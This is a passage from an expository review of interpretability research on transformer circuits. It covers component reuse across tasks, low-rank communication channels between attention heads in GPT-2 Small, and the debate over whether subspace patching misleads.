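The study also showed that a standard test of circuits is flawed, because a circuit can pass it without working as the model does. In this test, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the circuit still gives the right answer. The original circuit passed easily on the new prompts, and with three mentions of "Mary" its logit difference was 2.6 times that of the full model. It did so well because the test had cut the connections through which the circuit could have detected the repeated "Mary". The circuit could detect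 only the repeated "John", so it always ruled out "John", as it should.

### Are the shared parts needed for everything?

Two tasks might share a component because they use the same procedure, or because the model needs that component for almost anything. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that earlier studies of reuse, including the one by Merullo and colleagues, did not separate these cases.

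They studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effect of patching each component without a separate run for each one. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% by estimated effect in at least half of the examples. They then disabled each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

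If a circuit is specific to its task, disabling it should lower accuracy on that task the most. With EAP-IG, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits for unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, also overlapped.

Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in either. The 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects is a Jaccard index of 0.78. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did, so an overlap figure means little unless we know which method found the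 circuits.

This is a serious challenge to overlap as evidence of a shared procedure, but it applies less directly to attention heads than to FFNs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were FFNs and three were heads, one of which attended mainly to the start of the text. In the two Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of FFNs. Merullo and colleagues counted only heads, and they found less overlap with Greater Than and World Capitals, which suggests that the IOI heads are not simply necessary for every task. However, they never disabled the circuit for one task and measured the effect on another. The repair experiment comes closest to answering the objection because it tests how the heads interact.

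Large components recur from example to example but aren't specific to a task. Li and Subramani found the opposite when they repeated the analysis with individual units inside the FFNs. Disabling a task's own units lowered performance by 27 to 29 points more than disabling another task's, but a typical example shared only about 4% of its units with the circuit for its task.

### Shared heads with different messages

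Pavlick returned to the subject with a different group in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Using early decoding, they found what they call lexical task heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The output of these heads describes the task rather than the answer. When the model is prompted for the capital of Japan, for example, one such head produces "cities".

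Yang and colleagues compared prompts that give an instruction with prompts that give only examples. On average across 17 tasks, 73% of a task's lexical task heads appeared with both styles. The criterion is lenient, since a head counts if one of its top ten words fits the task in at least 10% of prompts. But they also showed that the shared heads have the same function in both styles. They saved the heads' average outputs from one style of prompt and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which made the model more likely to name the capital. Outputs from either style worked about equally well.

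The same head can carry different information in different tasks. Head 16.25 produces "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. When Yang and colleagues inserted outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, the model did not improve in the same way at naming capitals, although the two tasks can share heads. Counting shared heads would not reveal this difference. We could describe the sharing as reuse of a general function, labelling the task, but to predict the model's answer we also need to know the label.

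The group also repaired some, but not all, failing prompts by replacing the heads' outputs with stronger versions of their average outputs from successful prompts. This method requires knowing the task but, unlike the Colored Objects repair, not the answer to each question.

### A shared core with specialised parts

Other work from 2026, on contextual entrainment, suggests something between a common circuit and separate ones. Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to repeat words from earlier in the prompt. For example, if the prompt first states that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, the model is more likely to name Tokyo when completing a sentence about the capital of China. An earlier study attributed this largely to different heads for different relations.

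Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 heads whose removal best counteracts the effect. They did this for each of 19 relations, such as capitals, colours and parts of objects, and once for all of them mixed together. The mixed set shared about 33 heads with the average single-relation set, compared with 6 expected by chance. It also worked slightly better than the single-relation sets and did less damage to the model's ordinary answers.

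Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 heads in the mixed set turned up in at least one single-relation search, though about 63 of them would be expected to appear by chance in 19 random sets of 80 heads. A set found for one relation worked best on that relation, less well on similar ones and worst on unrelated ones. Every prompt asks the model to complete a simple relation, so the reuse spans a narrower range of tasks than IOI and Colored Objects do.

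Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, studied less similar tasks in Pythia-410M, a small model. They chose eight heads using only prompts made of repeated letters, in which the balance between two letters shifts the model's answer. Removing those heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on an ordinary English task that asks for the claim, out of two, that more reports support, compared with 0.8 points when random heads were removed from the same layers.

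### A change of priorities

Merullo and colleagues hoped that reusable parts would make it feasible to explain a whole model. Two leading teams in the field have since turned to other work. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well.

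Anthropic's team, which produced the framework that Merullo and colleagues built on, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards descriptions of models at other levels of abstraction. Part of the reason is urgency, as newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. People who read only a model's output may therefore miss misbehaviour that its internal activity would reveal.

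## Low-rank signals between attention layers

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues studied the signals that pass between attention heads. They searched the weights of GPT-2 Small for **communication channels**, which are low-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream that one component writes to and a later one reads from. They then tested what they found by running the model.

### The composition score

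Elhage and colleagues point out that, because the residual stream is a sum, multiplying the output weights of one component by the input weights of a later one gives "virtual weights" that connect the two directly, however many layers lie between them. Their **composition score** measures how large this product is:

CS(*W*₁, *W*₂) = ‖*W*₁*W*₂‖ / (‖*W*₁‖ · ‖*W*₂‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *W*₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix. *W*₂ is the later head's QK matrix if the signal affects where that head attends, and its OV matrix if the signal affects what that head copies. Dividing by the norms stops heads from scoring high just because their weights are large. A score of 0 means the later head can't read anything the earlier one writes.

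The score is very noisy when computed on whole matrices. Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads that interact in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

As a toy example, suppose a head writes with strength 10 in one direction and strength 1 in another, and a later head reads only the weaker direction, with strength 1. The product of the two matrices has a norm of 1, while the matrices themselves have norms of √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, and 1. The score is therefore 1/(10.05 × 1), or about 0.10, so the heads appear to barely interact even though everything the later head reads comes from the earlier one.

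Merullo and colleagues solved this with the **singular value decomposition** (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by strength:

*W* = *s*₀*u*₀*v*₀ᵀ + *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + …

Each piece has rank 1, so it reads along one direction and writes along one. Its strength is *s*. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick then computed the score for one piece of *W*₁ at a time. In the toy case, the strong piece scores 0 and the weak piece scores 1, because a piece's own strength cancels out of the fraction.

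A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such pieces. In practice, a later head reads along many directions, so even a piece that matches one of them perfectly scores well below 1. Merullo and colleagues therefore looked for pieces that scored far above the others in the same head.

### One piece of each inhibition head

GPT-2 Small has four known inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which steer mover head 9.9 away from the repeated name. In each, a single piece dominated communication with 9.9. In head 8.6, this was piece 2, written 8.6.2, which scored five standard deviations above the average. Duplicate token head 3.0 communicated with the inhibition heads mainly through two pieces.

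The method failed on a third kind of connection, key composition, in which an earlier head changes how strongly a token attracts a later head's attention. Merullo and colleagues tested head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, and induction head 5.5, which relies on 4.11's signal. No piece of 4.11 stood out, so a lack of outliers is not evidence that two heads don't interact.

A high score shows only that one head could influence another. To test whether the channels matter when the model runs, the researchers deleted single pieces by setting their strength to zero. They measured the effect with an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the highest-scoring piece of one inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, but deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect.

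They also tried the reverse, keeping only one piece of each inhibition head. The average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the pieces that the composition score had picked out, and to 0.04 when they kept each head's strongest piece instead. A head's strongest piece can therefore be almost irrelevant to a particular later head, as in the toy case.

### A signal for position

A rank-1 piece writes along a single line, so it can send only one number at a time. To find out what this number means, Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of the direction that its component 8.10.1 writes. They used 200 IOI sentences, half of which mention the right name first.

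Pushing the signal one way made the mover head avoid the first name, and pushing it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. Scaling the outputs of random heads, or pieces outside the channel, did not have this effect. The replacement also removed any information about the names that head 8.10 would normally have passed on. The signal therefore encodes the position of the name to avoid, not the name itself.

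In ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, they attend to the items already named.

Merullo and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Pythia-160m, a small model whose developers released versions saved during training. Inhibition head 6.6 acts on mover head 9.5 mainly through piece 6.6.2. Adding this piece to earlier versions strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

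They also used the composition score to look for unknown connections to 9.9 in GPT-2 Small. The strongest came from head 8.3, which seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. After text like "I see the pork. I am eating", it gave about 35% of its attention to the noun when the noun suited the verb and 5% when it didn't. But artificially adding the signal from 8.3 raised 9.9's attention to the word that 8.3 attended to only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied between examples. Researchers can use the composition score to find candidate connections, but they need experiments to find out what those connections do.

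### The Laundry List task

If the inhibition signal encodes position, it might also help the model pick an item from a longer list. Merullo and colleagues created the Laundry List task to test this. Each prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

GPT-2 Small gets worse at choosing the correct item from a list as the list grows, and it tends to choose the last item whether or not that is correct. This is surprising because attention lets a transformer read from any earlier position equally easily.

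Scaling one piece is enough to choose between two names, but with more objects it mostly moves the mover head's attention to the first or last item. The researchers therefore varied three pieces together, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They tried all 9,261 combinations of values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 and recorded which item the mover head attended to most.

The settings for each item occupied their own region of the three-dimensional space, and each added item took up a new wedge between the regions for the first and last items. At about 9 or 10 items, the wedges became small and began to fragment. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the channel has a limited capacity, and that the model fails on long lists partly because the items crowd one another.

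To see how much better the model could do, they set the three signals to values in the region for the correct item's index. Like the Colored Objects repair, this intervention requires knowing the correct answer. Accuracy on three-item lists rose from 64% to 86%. On eight-item lists it reached about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy on four-item lists.

The experiment is good evidence that the channel influences which item the model picks, but weaker evidence that crowding causes the errors. The map breaks up at about the list lengths where accuracy is poor, but longer lists are harder for other reasons too, and a grid with steps of 10 may make thin wedges look more broken than they are. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick acknowledge that their range of values may not be the best.

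Larger models also get worse on longer lists, though more slowly. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters stays accurate up to about 10 objects. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether scale can solve the problem and whether larger models use the same mechanism.

### Can patching a subspace mislead?

Experiments like these change a model's activations along a few chosen directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such changes can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

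They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

0 · (unit 1) + 2 · (unit 2) + 1 · (unit 3) = *x*

Only unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0. Now suppose that a researcher patches in the values from another input, *x*′, but only along the diagonal direction that combines units 1 and 2. The hidden values become

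((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*)

and the output is 2 · (*x*′ − *x*)/2 + *x*, which equals *x*′. The patch works perfectly, so the researcher might conclude that units 1 and 2 carry the signal. In fact the patch has used the variation in unit 1 to switch on unit 2.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They trained a direction inside the layer-8 FFN to switch the model's answer in the IOI task, although this FFN contributes almost nothing to the task. The table compares this patch with their other patches and with the inhibition channel that Merullo and colleagues tested in reply. The middle column shows the percentage by which each patch reduces the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100% the average preference for the right name disappears, and above 100% it reverses. The last column, interchange accuracy, shows how often the model switches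 to the wrong name.

| Patch in GPT-2 Small | Logit difference effect | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 FFN | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that FFN | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Inhibition channel (Merullo and colleagues) | 97.5% | 35% |
| Residual stream, direction the mover heads are most sensitive to | 111.5% | 45.1% |
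| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Merullo and colleagues compare their result with −8% and 0.0%, which they call a baseline. Those figures are for the whole FFN. The misleading direction, at 46.7% and 4.2%, is a more relevant comparison, and the inhibition channel still does much better than that.

A large effect alone does not rule out the illusion. The deletion experiments are better evidence, because removing a piece of an inhibition head weakens the model's ordinary behaviour, whereas removing a dormant route should change very little. Merullo and colleagues also chose their directions from the weights rather than training them to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues treat the position signal in the residual stream as a case where subspace patching works, and found that the inhibition heads write to it. Their objection is a serious warning about the method,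 but their results largely support this use of it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) had already rejected the word "illusion" before *Talking Heads* appeared, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test from the table, which removes the part of a direction that can't affect the output, to unit 3 of the tiny network. The patch lost 80% of its effect, so the test would reject the one unit that carries the signal.

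Wu and colleagues also criticise the logit difference measure. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as having an effect of about 50%, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter even if it can't change the answer alone. Both points apply to the inhibition channel. Its effect of 97.5% means that the average preference for the right name almost disappears, but the model switches its answer in only 35% of cases.

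Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the position signal is spread over many heads. Patching one trained direction in the residual stream after layer 8 switched about 70% of answers. The same method switched none when applied to any single head in that layer, and fewer than 20% when applied to heads 8.6 and 8.10 together. Merullo and colleagues were able to redirect the mover head with one piece, probably because they could make its signal much stronger than usual.

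### Opposed signals under the two name orders

*Talking Heads* relies heavily on earlier research into GPT-2 Small to choose which heads to examine. Its method is also limited in many newer models because they use rotary position embeddings. These rotate the vectors that a head compares by an amount that depends on their positions, so the head has no single fixed QK matrix that the composition score can use directly. The problem does not affect signals about what a head copies, since these involve only OV matrices.

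*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by applying the rotation to the incoming vectors first, which leaves one QK matrix per head. Its method, ACC++, starts from a case where a head attends strongly to a token. It splits the head's input by the earlier component that wrote it and by the singular directions of the QK matrix, then removes the most important contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention. Repeating this for earlier heads gives a circuit for a single prompt, and the model processes the prompt only once.

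Most signals in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma-2 2B used a single singular direction, which supports the idea that low-rank channels exist beyond the models that Merullo and colleagues studied.

In GPT-2 Small, the IOI circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. Many signals were similar in both groups, but those reaching head 9.9 at the last word pointed in roughly opposite directions, with a negative cosine similarity. We would expect this from a positional signal, since Merullo and colleagues could change which name was ignored by moving in either direction along one line.

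Franco and colleagues think the model uses different kinds of signals for the two name orders. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last word. When the right name comes first, the model seems to use broader clues about sentence structure. These descriptions are only suggestive, because they come from another language model that labelled the signals in one representative circuit for each order.

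The two accounts are compatible if the model computes the position in different ways but sends it to head 9.9 in a shared subspace. Confirming this would require a direct comparison, because Merullo and colleagues decomposed the heads that send the signal, while Franco and colleagues decomposed the head that receives it. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by prompt wording instead of name order, so the relative influence of the two differs between models.

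Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and tested it on a multilingual model, mGPT. Eickhoff and Pavlick had helped show in 2025 that a model can use the same components for IOI in different languages. Franco and colleagues confirmed this, but found that some of the signals between those components were specific to each language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though this finding is based on only six pairs of languages.

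### Parts smaller than a head

A head's signals can be low-rank even when its weight matrices are not. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, compared the QK matrices of five models with the models' attention scores on real texts. Typical QK matrices needed 38 to 75 singular components to account for 90% of their variance, while the attention scores needed 2 to 11. In GPT-2, the figures were 49 and 2. Lee concludes that a head has many directions available but uses only a few on any one text. Discarding a head's weaker components is therefore risky, because the head may use them on another text.

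Pieces of one head can also have different functions. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, decomposed heads and FFNs, then trained a mask to keep as few pieces as possible while preserving the model's predictions. A small share of the pieces closely reproduced the model's behaviour on tasks such as IOI. They also found several overlapping functions within single mover heads, and conclude that the computation is not strictly modular. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) supports using these pieces as units of analysis by reporting that singular directions can line up with features that affect attention. If so, the reusable parts that Merullo and colleagues hoped for may be directions within heads, and a model would have many more of them than heads.

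Eickhoff has applied similar methods to search models, which score how well a document matches a query. In 2024, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff found heads in one such model that detect repeated tokens and pass this information to later heads, which use it to compute relevance. In 2025, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff reported that a low-rank part of another search model's embedding matrix, the table of starting vectors for tokens, encodes how rare each word is. Conventional search engines also use word rarity to rank documents.
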